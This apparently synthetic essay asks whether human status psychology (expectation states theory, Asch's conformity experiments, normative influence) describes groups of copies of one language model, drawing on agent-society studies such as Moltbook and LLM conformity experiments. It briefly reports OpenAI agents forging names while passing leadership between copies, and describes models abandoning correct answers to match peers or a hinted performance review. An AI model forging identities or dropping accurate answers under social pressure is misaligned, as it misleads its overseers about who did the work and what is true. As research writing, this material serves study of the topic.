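# Where human status psychology fails to describe groups of copies of one language model

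## What status means in human groups, and what a copy of a model is

Status is a member's standing in a group, measured by the respect and influence that the other members grant. Sociologists have studied it since the early twentieth century, mostly in small groups of people with a shared task, such as juries, air crews and hospital staff. In the 2020s programmers began to build groups of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that exchange messages and divide up a task. Very often every member is a copy of the same model. Some of the behavior in these groups resembles that of people, as when one copy defers to another with a senior title, or drops a right answer because the rest of the group has a wrong one.

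Researchers often describe this behaviour with theories made for people. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) repeats a classic experiment on military rank with language models in place of servicemen, and *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapts experiments on peer pressure in much the same way. Applying these theories to models makes some sense, because models learn from human writing, which is full of examples of rank. But the theories also depend on facts about people that theorists rarely stated, because those facts were true of every group they considered.

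### Status, power and office

Barkett, following the sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway among others, treats status as a position that builds up from repeated acts of esteem, honour and respect. Power is control over resources that other people need, and a landlord can have a great deal of it over tenants who don't respect him. A formal office is a place on an organisation chart, with a title and duties, and it remains when the person who fills it leaves. Status, power and office usually go together, which is why everyday speech mixes them up, but a person can have one without the others. Colleagues may keep phoning a retired surgeon for advice, and a newly appointed manager may find that nobody listens. Because status consists of what others grant, nobody can quite create it by decree the way an employer can create an office.

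Evolutionary anthropologists distinguish two routes to high rank, prestige and dominance. People grant prestige freely, usually to someone whose skill or knowledge they hope to use or learn. They seek her out, imitate her and let her talk. Dominance is rank taken by force or threat, and others yield because yielding harms them less than fighting would. Workers who keep quiet while the foreman speaks may be responding to either. The two differ in what would end the deference. A foreman who rules by dominance loses his rank when he can no longer punish anyone, while one with prestige can lose it by turning out to be bad at the work. Prestige therefore depends on some way of knowing who is good, normally a track record that people remember, and dominance depends on members having something to lose.

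### How a visible trait turns into influence

By the mid-1960s sociologists had many findings that higher-status people had more influence in groups. In B-26 bomber crews, pilots swayed group decisions more than navigators did, and navigators more than gunners, even when the pilot was plainly wrong or the task was to make up a story, which has nothing to do with flying. In juries of strangers, sex and occupation predicted who talked and who became foreman. *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch, 1971; published as a journal article in 1972) gathered these results and proposed an explanation that belongs to what sociologists now call expectation states theory. *Status Organizing Processes* (Berger, Rosenholtz and Zelditch, 1980) later defined the theory's subject in general terms as any process by which beliefs about people's characteristics turn into visible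 inequalities when they interact.

The theory covers groups whose shared task has a better and a worse answer, and whose members may properly use one another's opinions to find it. Inside such a group the process runs like this:

1. Members differ in some visible trait, such as rank, sex or schooling. People value one form of the trait more than the other and link it to broad beliefs about ability, for example that officers are clever. Berger and colleagues call such a trait a diffuse status characteristic. When it is the only thing that sets two members apart, the difference alone brings the beliefs into play.
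2. Members carry those beliefs over to the task in hand, unless they already know that the trait and the task have nothing to do with each other. The name for this is the burden of proof. Irrelevance needs showing and relevance does not.
3. Each member forms an expectation of how well he and the other will perform, and the expectation matches the trait. The captain must be better at this, whatever "this" is.
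4. The expectation governs behaviour. The member from whom the group expects more receives more requests for an opinion, offers more suggestions, gets a warmer reception for them and gives way less often in a disagreement.

The expectation then reinforces itself, because someone who speaks often and meets with approval looks competent. *Status in Experimentally Produced Groups* (Sherif, White and Harvey, 1955) documented part of this loop. The researchers formed two small groups through joint activities, waited for a hierarchy to emerge, and then gave the members a vague task. Members' estimates of one another's performance followed the hierarchy, so rank biased the evidence that might have corrected the ranking.

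Berger and colleagues tested the theory directly on 180 Air Force staff sergeants. The experimenters told each man that his unseen partner was either an airman third class, well below him, or a captain, well above him. In fact the partner was another staff sergeant. They also said the partner came from a distant unit, so that a "captain" could not give the subject orders. This removed the influence of office and threat about as far as a laboratory can. The sergeants then looked at large rectangles made up of small black and white ones and judged which colour covered more area. The patterns were so close to half and half that nobody could really tell, but the experimenters insisted that each had a right answer and that finding it took "contrast sensitivity", an ability they had made up for the experiment.

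On each trial a sergeant made a first choice, saw what he believed was his partner's choice on a panel of lights that the experimenters controlled, and then made a final choice. A switch after a disagreement counted as deference, which means changing one's own judgement towards another member's. Sergeants who knew only their partner's rank switched 19 per cent of the time when they believed he was an airman and 25 per cent when they believed he was a captain. About a third of the men were also told that they had scored higher than the airman, or lower than the captain, on an Army classification test, and that the test predicted success at this task. They switched 12 per cent of the time with the airman and 26 per cent with the captain.

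The evidence for that larger gap is solid. The gap for rank alone is only about one and a half standard errors, based on the published standard deviations, which would be weak evidence by itself. Some sergeants said in interviews afterwards that they doubted they were much abler than younger enlisted men. An earlier experiment by Moore, which Berger and colleagues recount, adds some support for an effect of status alone. Moore told 85 junior-college students that their partner came either from a nearby high school or from Stanford. The students held to their own choices more firmly against the high-school pupil, and it made little difference whether they had been told that the school predicted success at the task.

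Later variations show what strengthens and weakens the effect. Differences in pay can produce it, as when experimenters paid one partner 25 cents a trial and the other 10, based on an unrelated test score, and the rates influenced which partner deferred to the other. The effect is weaker when partners have something in common. Students were less influenced by a partner's different race or more prestigious college when they learned that the partner was their own age. Copies of one model seem to be the extreme case of similarity, since they differ only in what someone has written into their instructions.

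### Asch's lines, and two reasons to follow a majority

The sergeants faced one partner. In the related case of conformity, a person gives up the answer he would give alone for the majority's answer. The standard demonstration comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch. A student sat in a classroom with six to eight accomplices and had to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the accomplices all named the same wrong line, which was off by at least three quarters of an inch, and the student spoke after nearly all of them. The pressure was mild, since the accomplices had instructions not to stare at the student or act surprised at his answers (Asch, 1956, *Studies of Independence and Conformity*).

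People who judge these lines alone are wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that 123 students facing the false majority went along with it in 36.8 per cent of their answers, though about a quarter of the students never did. One opponent produced 3.6 per cent errors, two produced 13.6 and three produced 31.8, after which extra opponents added little. A single ally who gave the right answer cut the errors to a quarter of their previous level. (Soffer and colleagues cite Asch's first report, from 1951, for a fall from about 32 per cent to 5.5.) Errors also dropped, to 9 per cent, when one accomplice gave an answer even worse than the majority's, so a good part of the majority's influence came from its being unanimous.

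Later experiments have replicated the effect, at a somewhat lower level. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, ran the experiment in Bern with 210 people and found an error rate of 33 per cent, or 25 per cent when they paid for correct answers. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications in which the error rate averaged 25 per cent.

The students who yielded gave different reasons. Some concluded that they must be wrong. Others took their disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves and tried to hide it. Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, turned this difference into a distinction that social psychology still uses, between informational influence, which is following others because one takes their answers as evidence, and normative influence, which is following them to win approval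 or avoid rejection.

Normative and informational influence usually occur together, so the experimenters varied the setting of Asch's task to separate them. Each subject faced a majority that gave the wrong answer on 24 trials. Subjects who sat face to face with the accomplices made an average of 7.1 errors in the majority's direction. Those who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons made 5.9. Another set of subjects also sat behind partitions but heard that the five most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, and they made 12.5. The prize gave subjects no information about the lines. If anything, it gave them a reason to be accurate, yet errors doubled. Seven of the fifteen people in that condition spontaneously mentioned an obligation to the others, while nobody did in the matching condition without a prize. It is hard to explain these results as anything but normative influence.

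The 5.9 errors made behind partitions are still far more than people make alone. Deutsch and Gerard attribute most of the remaining errors to informational influence. It probably doesn't explain all of them, since they concede that some subjects never grasped that their answers were anonymous. The number fell to 1.4 when subjects wrote down their own answers before seeing the others'. In the mid-1950s, Deutsch and Gerard also pointed out that informational influence need not come from a person. Someone who trusts a measuring instrument or a computing machine may revise a judgement when it disagrees, and this could be called normative only "in the most indirect sense". They did not consider machines that revise their own judgements.

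### Weights, context, session and sampling

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, software adjusts these numbers until the model predicts a huge amount of text well, then adjusts them further until the model's answers suit the developer. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, even while the model is in use.

A copy's context is all the text it can read at a given moment, including its instructions, the messages it has received and its own earlier output. The developer's standing instructions, which usually come first, are called the system prompt. They may make one copy a "reviewer" and another a "project manager". To produce an answer, the software splits the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then uses the context and its weights to compute a score for every possible next token. The software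 picks one token, adds it to the context and repeats the process. The maximum length of the context varies widely between models. Of the two models that Barkett used, one could take in about a million tokens and the other about 16,000.

Picking the token usually involves chance, and this step is called sampling. If $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, the probability of choosing that token is

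$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. A low temperature favours the leading candidate and a high one spreads the choices out. Suppose a question comes down to one token, "yes" or "no", and the model gives them 70 and 30 per cent at a temperature of 1. At 0.7, the setting in Barkett's experiment, the split becomes 77 to 23. Near zero the answer is always "yes". Put the question to a thousand copies at 0.7 and about 770 will answer yes and 230 no, and nothing separates the two camps except the draw.

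A copy is one running instance of a model, with the same weights as the others but its own context. A data centre can load the weights once and use them to process many contexts in parallel. Nothing passes from one context to another unless a program transfers it. In Barkett's experiment, the two members of each pair ran separately with no shared memory, and a script pasted each one's rating into the other's context. A session is one continuous run of a copy. When it ends, the context is lost unless a person or program has saved part of it.

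Copies of one model can differ almost only in what their contexts contain and in the random draws used to sample their outputs, though rounding in the hardware adds small differences. They are more like one person at a single moment, placed in a thousand rooms at once with a different letter on each desk, than like identical twins, who have led separate lives. The comparison fails after a few hours, because the person in each room would have begun to learn and change in ways that fixed weights do not allow.

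### What the human theories take for granted

A group of copies differs from a committee of people for three kinds of reasons, which are easy to confuse. First, copying gives the members equal skill, the same knowledge, and a tendency to make the same mistakes. These differences shrink if another company's model replaces half the group. Second, the members are language models, so they have fixed weights, no body or income, and manners picked up from human text, as would a mixed group of models. The remaining differences come from how the system is deployed, and an engineer could change most of them in an afternoon. Whoever runs the system decides whether a copy keeps notes between sessions, whether it has a lasting name, whether it sees the others' answers before giving its own, and whether anything happens to it if the work is bad.

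Theories of human status rely on at least four things that such differences might remove.

Status in human groups depends partly on members being remembered. The process that expectation states theory describes can start with little memory, since the sergeants deferred to a captain they had never met and the juries consisted of strangers. But members cannot accumulate esteem, or earn prestige from a track record, unless the group remembers who was right before. A copy of a language model with fixed weights carries nothing from one session to the next by itself, and whether a saved file makes up for that depends on the deployment. Copying also makes it unclear whether a good reputation belongs to one copy or equally to all thousand.

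Normative influence and dominance both require that exclusion hurts. The people who gave wrong answers to help their group win theatre tickets felt that they owed the others something, and Asch's students sat among peers who might think them foolish. Copying a language model has little bearing on whether it has anything like that discomfort. But copying does change what exclusion means when an operator can shut out one copy and, a second later, start another with the same weights and context.

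Rank also has to bring benefits over time. Barkett summarises research on organisations in which higher positions bring autonomy, control and material rewards, and in which the prospect of promotion makes people lower down work harder. This explains why people compete for rank as well as recognise it, but it assumes that a member will still be there to receive the rewards and will have some use for them. Whether a copy of a model meets these conditions depends on the model and how it is deployed.

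The last assumption is that people's judgements are partly independent, even though jurors read the same newspapers and sergeants go through the same training. Informational influence is reasonable only to the extent that another person's answer adds information, and three witnesses are worth more than one because they stood in different places. Asch thought that consensus is productive only if "each individual contribute independently out of his experience and insight". Copies of one model have no separate experience outside their contexts, and on the same question they may well make the same mistake before any of them has read the others' answers. Here the problem does come from copying itself, and a saved file or a lasting name would do little to fix it.

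## Whether rank and reputation survive the end of a session

A surgeon whose colleagues all forgot her past operations overnight would keep her skill but lose her reputation. Something similar happens to a group of copies whenever a session ends, and this suggests an argument that copies can't have lasting rank:

1. In human groups, rank accumulates because members remember who did what.
2. A copy remembers what the others did only until its session ends.
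3. So a group of copies starts every session without a hierarchy and has to build a new one.

The claim that people keep their status because others remember them is mostly right about prestige, but it leaves out written records such as diplomas and the rank that strangers grant on sight. The claim that copies forget their ranking when a session ends is right if nobody saves the context. Even then, it does not quite follow that rank ends with the session. Something outside the copies might keep a record, or the copies might form the same hierarchy every time they start over.

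### The same group with and without notes

Suppose three copies of one model, A, B and C, spend Monday repairing a payroll program. A happens to open the tax tables first and finds the causes of three faults in a row, while B and C suspect the wrong cause each time.

If the session continues, the contexts of B and C contain three messages in which A was right and they were wrong, so they have a reason to trust A's opinion more when a fourth fault turns up. All three have the same weights, and A's advantage comes from having read the tax tables, which the others haven't. That advantage covers payroll tax and little else, and B could remove it by opening the same file. Rank can build up for as long as the messages stay in the context, but in a very long session the software eventually has to drop or summarise the oldest ones.

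Suppose the operator ends Monday's session and starts three new copies on Tuesday, with the original instructions and no notes. None of the new copies, including A, has a record that A did well on Monday, and none has read the tax tables. Monday's hierarchy is gone, but the same one may form again. If the instructions tell A to start with the tax tables, A will probably lead again on Tuesday and every later day, and an observer could easily mistake this for a reputation.

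There is some evidence that parts of a group's social structure can re-form even when no agent remembers them. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026), fifty agents talked freely for about 70 hours. All ran on one model, but each had its own persona (a written description of a character) and a memory that it wrote itself. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, with nothing carried over between runs. In every run, contact narrowed from nearly everyone to a few lasting pairs. Pairs that formed in at least five of the ten runs were 2.7 times as common as expected by chance, given how sociable each agent was. This recurrence appeared only with the main model and set of personas, and it concerns who talked to whom, not who deferred to whom.

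In the last version of the example, each new copy on Tuesday reads a saved file containing the note "A found all three faults on Monday. Ask A about payroll." The note gives B and C a reason to defer to A from the first message, even though Tuesday's A found nothing on Monday and has not read the tax tables. If the operator had given the label A to a different copy, the other two would have deferred to that copy in the same way. If the operator also saved the working notes that Monday's A made on the tax tables, deference would make sense again, but the expert would be whichever copy read those notes.

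Alisch and colleagues tested how much an agent's character depends on its notes. They gave twenty ordinary agents either the memory or the persona of one strongly authoritarian agent. Either transplant moved the recipients about 60 per cent of the way towards the donor on a battery of personality measures, with memory having a slightly larger effect. In a running world, an agent that restarted with another's memory and conversation behaved like that other agent from its next turn. The personality results all come from a single, rather extreme donor. If they hold more widely, group members who know an agent by its behaviour will recognise it in any copy that receives its memory file.

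### Reputation or office

A fixed role prompt creates something very like an official position. If the instructions call one copy the lead reviewer, every session will have a lead reviewer, whichever copy gets the title and however badly the last one did. Only the person who writes the instructions can remove the title.

A notes file can work differently, provided that the members keep writing in it. If A misleads the others four times on Tuesday and they note it down, Wednesday's copies have a reason to trust A less. Rank that falls after bad work is closer to prestige than to office. But this prestige belongs to a name and a file, and the operator can hand both to another copy, or to two copies at once, which would then have equal claims to Monday's success. (In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents handed leadership from copy to copy and forged names, as a later section describes.)

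Among people, such a transfer would soon be noticed, because someone who took over the surgeon's name and case notes would still be unable to operate. Copies already have the same skill, so the notes contain nearly everything that made the first A more useful than B and C. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) offers some evidence that such notes are valuable. In its coding experiments, teams did better when each agent kept its own memory than when all of them shared one. The paper attributes this to the agents' different roles, because procedures that help a debugger can hinder a planner. A copy that opens a long debugging file may therefore deserve more trust about bugs than a copy without one. The nearest human equivalent is probably an official post with very good records, which let a new holder immediately live up to the reputation that earlier holders earned.

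How much of the record matters also depends on what the software retrieves. The agents in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) keep dated memories of agendas, votes and discussions. One entry for an agent called Luke reads, in full, "I voted for Julia." The program puts only ten entries back into the prompt, chosen by date and simulation phase, so a leader's early successes can be missing from the prompt within a few rounds even though the file still contains them.

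### Influence on Moltbook

The largest body of evidence on rank among agents comes from Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. Agents post, comment and vote in topical communities, and each account has a running score called karma. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agents run on various models and have different standing instructions. Because they are not a group of copies, evidence from Moltbook can show whether rank lasts in a crowd of agents, but not how being copies of one model affects this.

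Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for lasting leaders in the site's first twelve days. They put its size at about 2.6 million registered agents, though most were silent, and their data contain 290,251 posts by 38,830 accounts and about 1.8 million comments. For each day they drew a network in which every comment or reply is a link from its writer to the agent it answers. Then they computed PageRank, a measure invented for ordering web pages. An agent scores highly if many others comment on its posts, and more highly still if those others have high scores themselves. The researchers sorted the agents by score and looked for the largest drop from one agent to the next,

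$$\Delta_i = PR_i - PR_{i+1},$$

where $PR_i$ is the score of the agent in place $i$. They called every agent above that drop a supernode. With scores of 0.05, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.009, for example, the first two agents would be supernodes. In a lasting hierarchy the same names would appear day after day.

Rank and reputation did not last among the agents on Moltbook. The top agents' share of all PageRank fell sharply after the first few days and stayed low. There were never more than a handful of supernodes, and they were different agents on different days. Li, Li and Zhou also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Thirty got no comments, and only five got comments that named any user or post. Only one of those five got valid references, and these did not agree with one another. The researchers conclude that influence on Moltbook is transient, and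 they attribute this to the absence of a shared social memory.

The finding looks sound for those twelve days, but the explanation is a conjecture, because the study had no comparison group with a shared memory. Researchers disagree on whether the agents have their own memories. Li, Li and Zhou write in a comparison of platforms that they do, whereas Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, write that they have none across sessions. Owners set up their own agents, so each description may be true of some agents. A file called SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality, does persist. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), behaviour follows this file far more than it follows feedback from other agents, and some agents can edit the file.

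Turnover could explain much of the transience, because an agent that has left cannot lead even if the others remember it. Zerhoudi and colleagues followed the site for forty days and found that 92.7 per cent of agents with at least five actions had gone silent two days before the end. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Let There Be Claws* that the median account was active for only two and a half minutes in the first twelve days.

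People also steered some of the agents. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that about 17,000 human owners were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a security hole let people post as any agent. To estimate how common steering was, Li assumed that an agent on a timer posts at regular intervals and that prompting it by hand makes the timing irregular. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous by this measure and 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced. Irregular accounts were the first to return after a shutdown that forced owners to log in again, which supports the method. But 54.8 per cent may be too high, because Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active lasting accounts and attributed it to scripts that run in rapid bursts.

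PageRank also differs from status, because comments measure attention and an account can attract attention without being respected. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, posts by accounts with negative karma drew 63 comments on average, well above the site's norm.

Votes come closer to measuring esteem, and by that measure Moltbook looks much more hierarchical. Price and colleagues found that the top 1 per cent of accounts received 97 per cent of all upvotes. The quarter of accounts that started posting earliest averaged 1,692 upvotes each, and the last quarter averaged 1.9. Price and colleagues acknowledge that part of this difference is due to the early accounts having had more days to collect votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that an author's karma was the best predictor they measured of whether a post gets any response. These findings are a problem for the argument from forgetting, because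 the website stores the votes, and an account's rank can therefore outlast every session even if no agent remembers anything about it.

It is less clear that karma reflects anything the agents did. The account with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had written four posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation between karma and followers (0.001), while *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 and interprets it as trust in agents with a proven record. When karma is this unequal, a few extreme accounts can create or remove a correlation, so the results may differ only because the studies included different accounts. Even a correlation of 0.43 is weak evidence of trust, because one prominent post can bring an account both votes and followers.

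Studies of the site also differ on whether agents respond to esteem. Li, Li and Zhou found that agents' later posts did not become more like the ones that had earned them votes. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and report that many, especially those with high karma, posted more after their most popular post than before it. Both results can be true, since the first concerns what agents wrote and the second how much. But Feng and colleagues' measure has a weakness, because an agent whose most popular post came early would have most of its posts after it even if the votes had no effect.

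Groups on Moltbook can also keep a stable character without their members learning it. Li, Han and colleagues studied 42 Moltbook communities and found that their vocabularies grew further apart over 18 weeks, although long-standing members did not change how they wrote. Newcomers tended to join communities whose language already matched their own, and members who matched stayed longer. Someone who saw only the vocabularies might conclude that the members had adapted to one another.

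### Chirper, where agents remember

Chirper.ai, a site similar to X, gives every agent a memory of its own past posts and actions. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 of its agents from April 2023 to May 2024. The agents' posts gradually moved away from the character descriptions they started with. The similarity between connected agents also rose about sixfold in a year. The same rise appeared among 4,805 agents that never had a character description, so it does not come from the starting prompts alone.

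The contrast with Moltbook, where commenting on a post had no visible effect on what an agent wrote next, fits the idea that influence needs memory to accumulate. The comparison is loose because the two sites differ in their models and dates, and Hashemi and Macy had a year of data while Li, Li and Zhou had twelve days. Chirper's agents also had very unequal follower counts, but that doesn't show whether the same agents stayed at the top.

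### Switching memory and reputation on and off

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a record. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, used twenty agents, all copies of GPT-4o mini, and wrote public-spirited preferences into some of their descriptions and selfish ones into others. In the simplest of three games, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. After each meeting, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner with a score from −1 to 1, which it later used to decide whether to keep dealing with that partner. Agents could also gossip about a partner to others. The researchers then removed these features separately and together. The table gives the rate of cooperation at the end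 of the runs.

| What agents could use | Two-player game | Energy-saving programme | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The agents in the bottom row still had an ordinary memory of past events, so memory alone did not sustain cooperation. They lacked a running judgement of each partner to consult when they next had to choose. When agents had such judgements, those with good scores formed clusters and cut off those with bad scores. This is good evidence that copies can have reputations that affect how other copies treat them. However, the agents had identical weights, so their reputations mostly reflected what the researchers had written in their descriptions.

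Memory can also prevent a stable order from forming. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash moved around a plane and played a similar game with their neighbours. Without memory, they settled into stable groups of cooperators. Even a little memory sharply reduced cooperation. As memory grew longer, groups first formed and collapsed in cycles, then gave way to scattered defection. The agents' written reasoning may explain this, since they interpreted their past more negatively when they remembered more of it.

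A longer record of a partner's conduct doesn't reliably help either. *CoopEval* (2026) varied how much of this record agents could see in a two-player game of the same type. In one version, the average score across six models fell from 1.49 to 1.41 when the window grew from two to three. In another, it rose from 1.36 to 1.41 when the window grew from three to four. These experiments measure cooperation and the choice of partners, not deference, so they bear on rank only indirectly. But they suggest that the effect of memory depends much less on how far back it goes than on what agents write down and how the model later interprets it.

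### Forgetting as a choice of deployment

An engineer could object that the argument from forgetting describes a way of running models that developers are already abandoning. OpenClaw, the program behind most Moltbook agents, runs continuously on its owner's machine and by default wakes the agent every half hour. Long-running agents with saved memory are now common, and developers have good practical reasons to build them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a test of linked tasks spread over several sessions, in which agents with a memory system completed more than 80 per cent of the tasks and agents with only a long context completed about 45 per cent. The survey argues that having a memory often matters more than the choice of model.

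Whether a language model forgets at the end of a session depends on how it is deployed, so predictions that rely on forgetting hold only where operators choose it. For example, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) presents a theorem that agents with no memory or short tenure cannot sustain effort when checks on their work are imperfect. In its simulation, average effort was 0.556 under a scheme with regular reviews and promotions, and at most 0.0036 under fixed contracts. These results match the theorem's prediction, but the simulation did not involve real language models. An operator who gives agents a long tenure also removes the condition that the prediction depends on.

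Even with memory, a group of copies differs from a human team because an operator can choose which copies get it. In the payroll example, a saved record that A did well supports A's rank on Tuesday. But A's saved notes on the tax tables can weaken that rank, since the operator can give them to B and C as easily as to the new A. Copies with the same weights can come much closer to passing on their experience in a file than a surgeon with twenty years of practice could. Once all three copies have read the notes, B and C have no reason to defer to A about payroll.

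## Whether copies have anything to fear from exclusion or low rank

People often keep deferring to someone after their reasons for doing so are gone. A junior doctor may go along with a consultant she knows is wrong because contradicting him in front of colleagues could lose her a reference, or just because she dreads the silence afterwards. Normative influence depends on consequences like these, and it is unclear whether a copy of a language model faces any of them.

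### Why exclusion and low rank hurt people

*The Need to Belong* (Baumeister and Leary, 1995) argues that people need to belong almost as badly as they need food. A person wants frequent, pleasant contact with a few others who will stay in their life and keep caring about them. Friendly chats with a stream of strangers do not satisfy this need. The paper traces the need to evolution. Groups shared food, watched for predators and looked after orphans, and a person alone did badly when competing with a group. People who felt distress at being left out stayed close to the group and were more likely to survive and have children.

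Leary later argued in *Making Sense of Self-Esteem* that self-esteem is a running estimate of how much other people value their relationships with us. It drops when rejection becomes likely, while we can still do something about it. This would explain why a failure that others know about damages self-esteem far more than a private one. If self-esteem were only our own judgment of ourselves, it shouldn't matter whether others knew.

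Psychologists often study exclusion with an online game called Cyberball. The player believes he is tossing a ball with two or more other people, but a program controls the other players. In the exclusion condition, he gets the ball twice at the start and never again. In *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues (2015) pooled 120 of these studies, with 11,869 participants. Measures included mood, behaviour towards others, and people's sense of belonging, self-esteem, control and meaningful existence. On average, excluded players scored worse than included players by more than 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average included player scores better than about 92 per cent of excluded players. The size of the effect depended little on the number of players or the length of the game.

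The experimenters in *How low can you go?* tried to make the exclusion harmless by convincing people that they were playing against a computer. The players reported about as much harm as before. So exclusion can hurt when nobody has done the excluding and no relationship is at stake. (These were reports of feelings. They don't show that anyone would give a wrong answer to please a computer.)

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, make a similar case for rank. They use status to mean what anthropologists call prestige, and distinguish it from belonging because a well-liked colleague can have very little status. For the desire for status to count as a basic motive, it has to meet four conditions: status must affect long-term well-being and health, the desire must drive many kinds of behaviour, it must not be a by-product of another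 motive, and people everywhere must have it.

In friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people one standard deviation higher in status reported well-being about 0.45 standard deviations higher. Business students who moved from the classroom to a job became happier if their standing rose and less happy if it fell. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted long-term feelings better than satisfying any other need did.

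The hardest condition to meet is that the desire for status must not be a by-product of another desire. Leary, among others, thinks that people seek status in order to be accepted. Anderson and colleagues reply that status predicts well-being even after controlling for how accepted people feel. That is a fair reply, though the large survey asked whether people felt treated with respect and proud of something, which is quite different from being looked up to. One experiment manipulated status, but only by asking people to imagine talking to someone of high or low standing, so it provides little evidence about long-term health. Both sides assume a creature whose well-being depends on other people over a long life, and for copies that assumption matters more than the dispute.

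### What copying alone would remove

A thought experiment helps separate the effects of copying from the effects of being a language model. Suppose engineers could scan a surgeon's brain and start a thousand software copies of it at the same moment. Each copy would have her skill, her memories, her pride and her horror of being left out.

Copies of one model that treat patients would have little basis for rank at first, because none would know anything the others didn't. Within weeks, treating different patients would give them different knowledge. If each copy ran for only one afternoon, promotion would also be pointless, because the promoted copy would stop running before it could benefit.

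A copied surgeon would still fear exclusion. If the other 999 copies stopped speaking to her, she would be as miserable as the original surgeon would have been, and it would not comfort her that surgeons just like her still had company. A short life would not protect her either, since people suffer when they are excluded from Cyberball, a brief game with strangers. Copying can therefore remove some of the reasons for granting rank and most of the rewards of having it, but not the motive for seeking it. If copies of a language model don't fear exclusion, that is because they are language models, and a mixed group of models from several companies would not fear it either.

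### The argument that a copy has nothing to lose

For language models the argument runs as follows:

1. Normative influence requires that deviating from the group has a cost, and somebody has to keep track of who deviated in order to impose it.
2. A copy that runs for one short session bears no such cost. It has no salary or friends, and tomorrow's copies will not know that it disagreed.
3. So when a copy gives up a right answer for the majority's wrong one, either it takes the others' answers as evidence, or it is reacting to the text in its context out of a habit that it acquired in training.

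Even in people, normative influence doesn't require anyone to keep track of the consequences of deviating. Deutsch and Gerard's subjects conformed more when they answered anonymously with theatre tickets at stake than when they answered face to face. People whom a computer excluded reacted even though they had no relationship to lose. Normative influence in people seems to need only a disposition to act as if deviating would harm them. Evolution and upbringing produced that disposition in settings where deviating did harm people, and it persists where there is no such harm.

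A language model might have picked up something similar from human writing. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, accept that models are "not creatures of need", but they define an agent as having a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is threatened. Some stakes come from the context, such as a prompt to collect points, and disappear with it. Others, which they call emulated stakes, come from training and persist in the weights. They cite a simulation in which the prompt told agents only that they would die if their energy fell below zero. When a task required crossing a lethal zone, several models, including GPT-4o, completed it only 33 per cent of the time. No copy lost anything by "dying", but stories in which people avoid death are common in the training text.

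Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, looked for an emulated stake in other people's approval. They put six models, one at a time, in an imaginary meeting of twenty people who were voting on which fruit to display in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference, say for the apple, and reported that several others preferred the banana. Neither fruit is correct, so the others' opinions carry little evidence. The researchers then changed one sentence of the prompt at a time:

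- With a named ballot instead of a secret one, four of the six models voted with their peers more often.
- When the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review, five did.
- When it described the peers as regular teammates and not as temporary collaborators, four did.

GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but conformed much more when its performance review depended on the vote. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, didn't react to any of the changes. Five of the models also conformed more when the peers had seen the room and noted its colours and lighting, which is informational influence.

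Neither the review nor the teammates existed, so the results are evidence that describing a social penalty can be enough to produce conformity, and they count against the view that copies respond only to evidence. They are weaker evidence of how strong or general the effect is. The researchers set the temperature to zero for three of the models and to 0.1 for the two Llama models, so for these five the 120 repetitions of each test come close to repeating a single answer. A sentence about a performance review may also hint at which vote the prompt's writer wants. Bito and colleagues found that, in the early layers of one model, a named ballot and well-informed peers changed the internal activity in different directions. They suggest that the two kinds of conformity have different mechanisms, but two sentences with different meanings would probably produce different activity anyway.

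### Seven wrong peers

Unlike Bito and colleagues, who told their models about negative consequences, Soffer and colleagues told theirs only who the peers were. Their study is therefore a better test of how a group can affect a model without any threat or promise. They tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The nine tasks were a text version of Asch's line-comparison task, four sets of science questions at school and college level, and four sets of reasoning problems.

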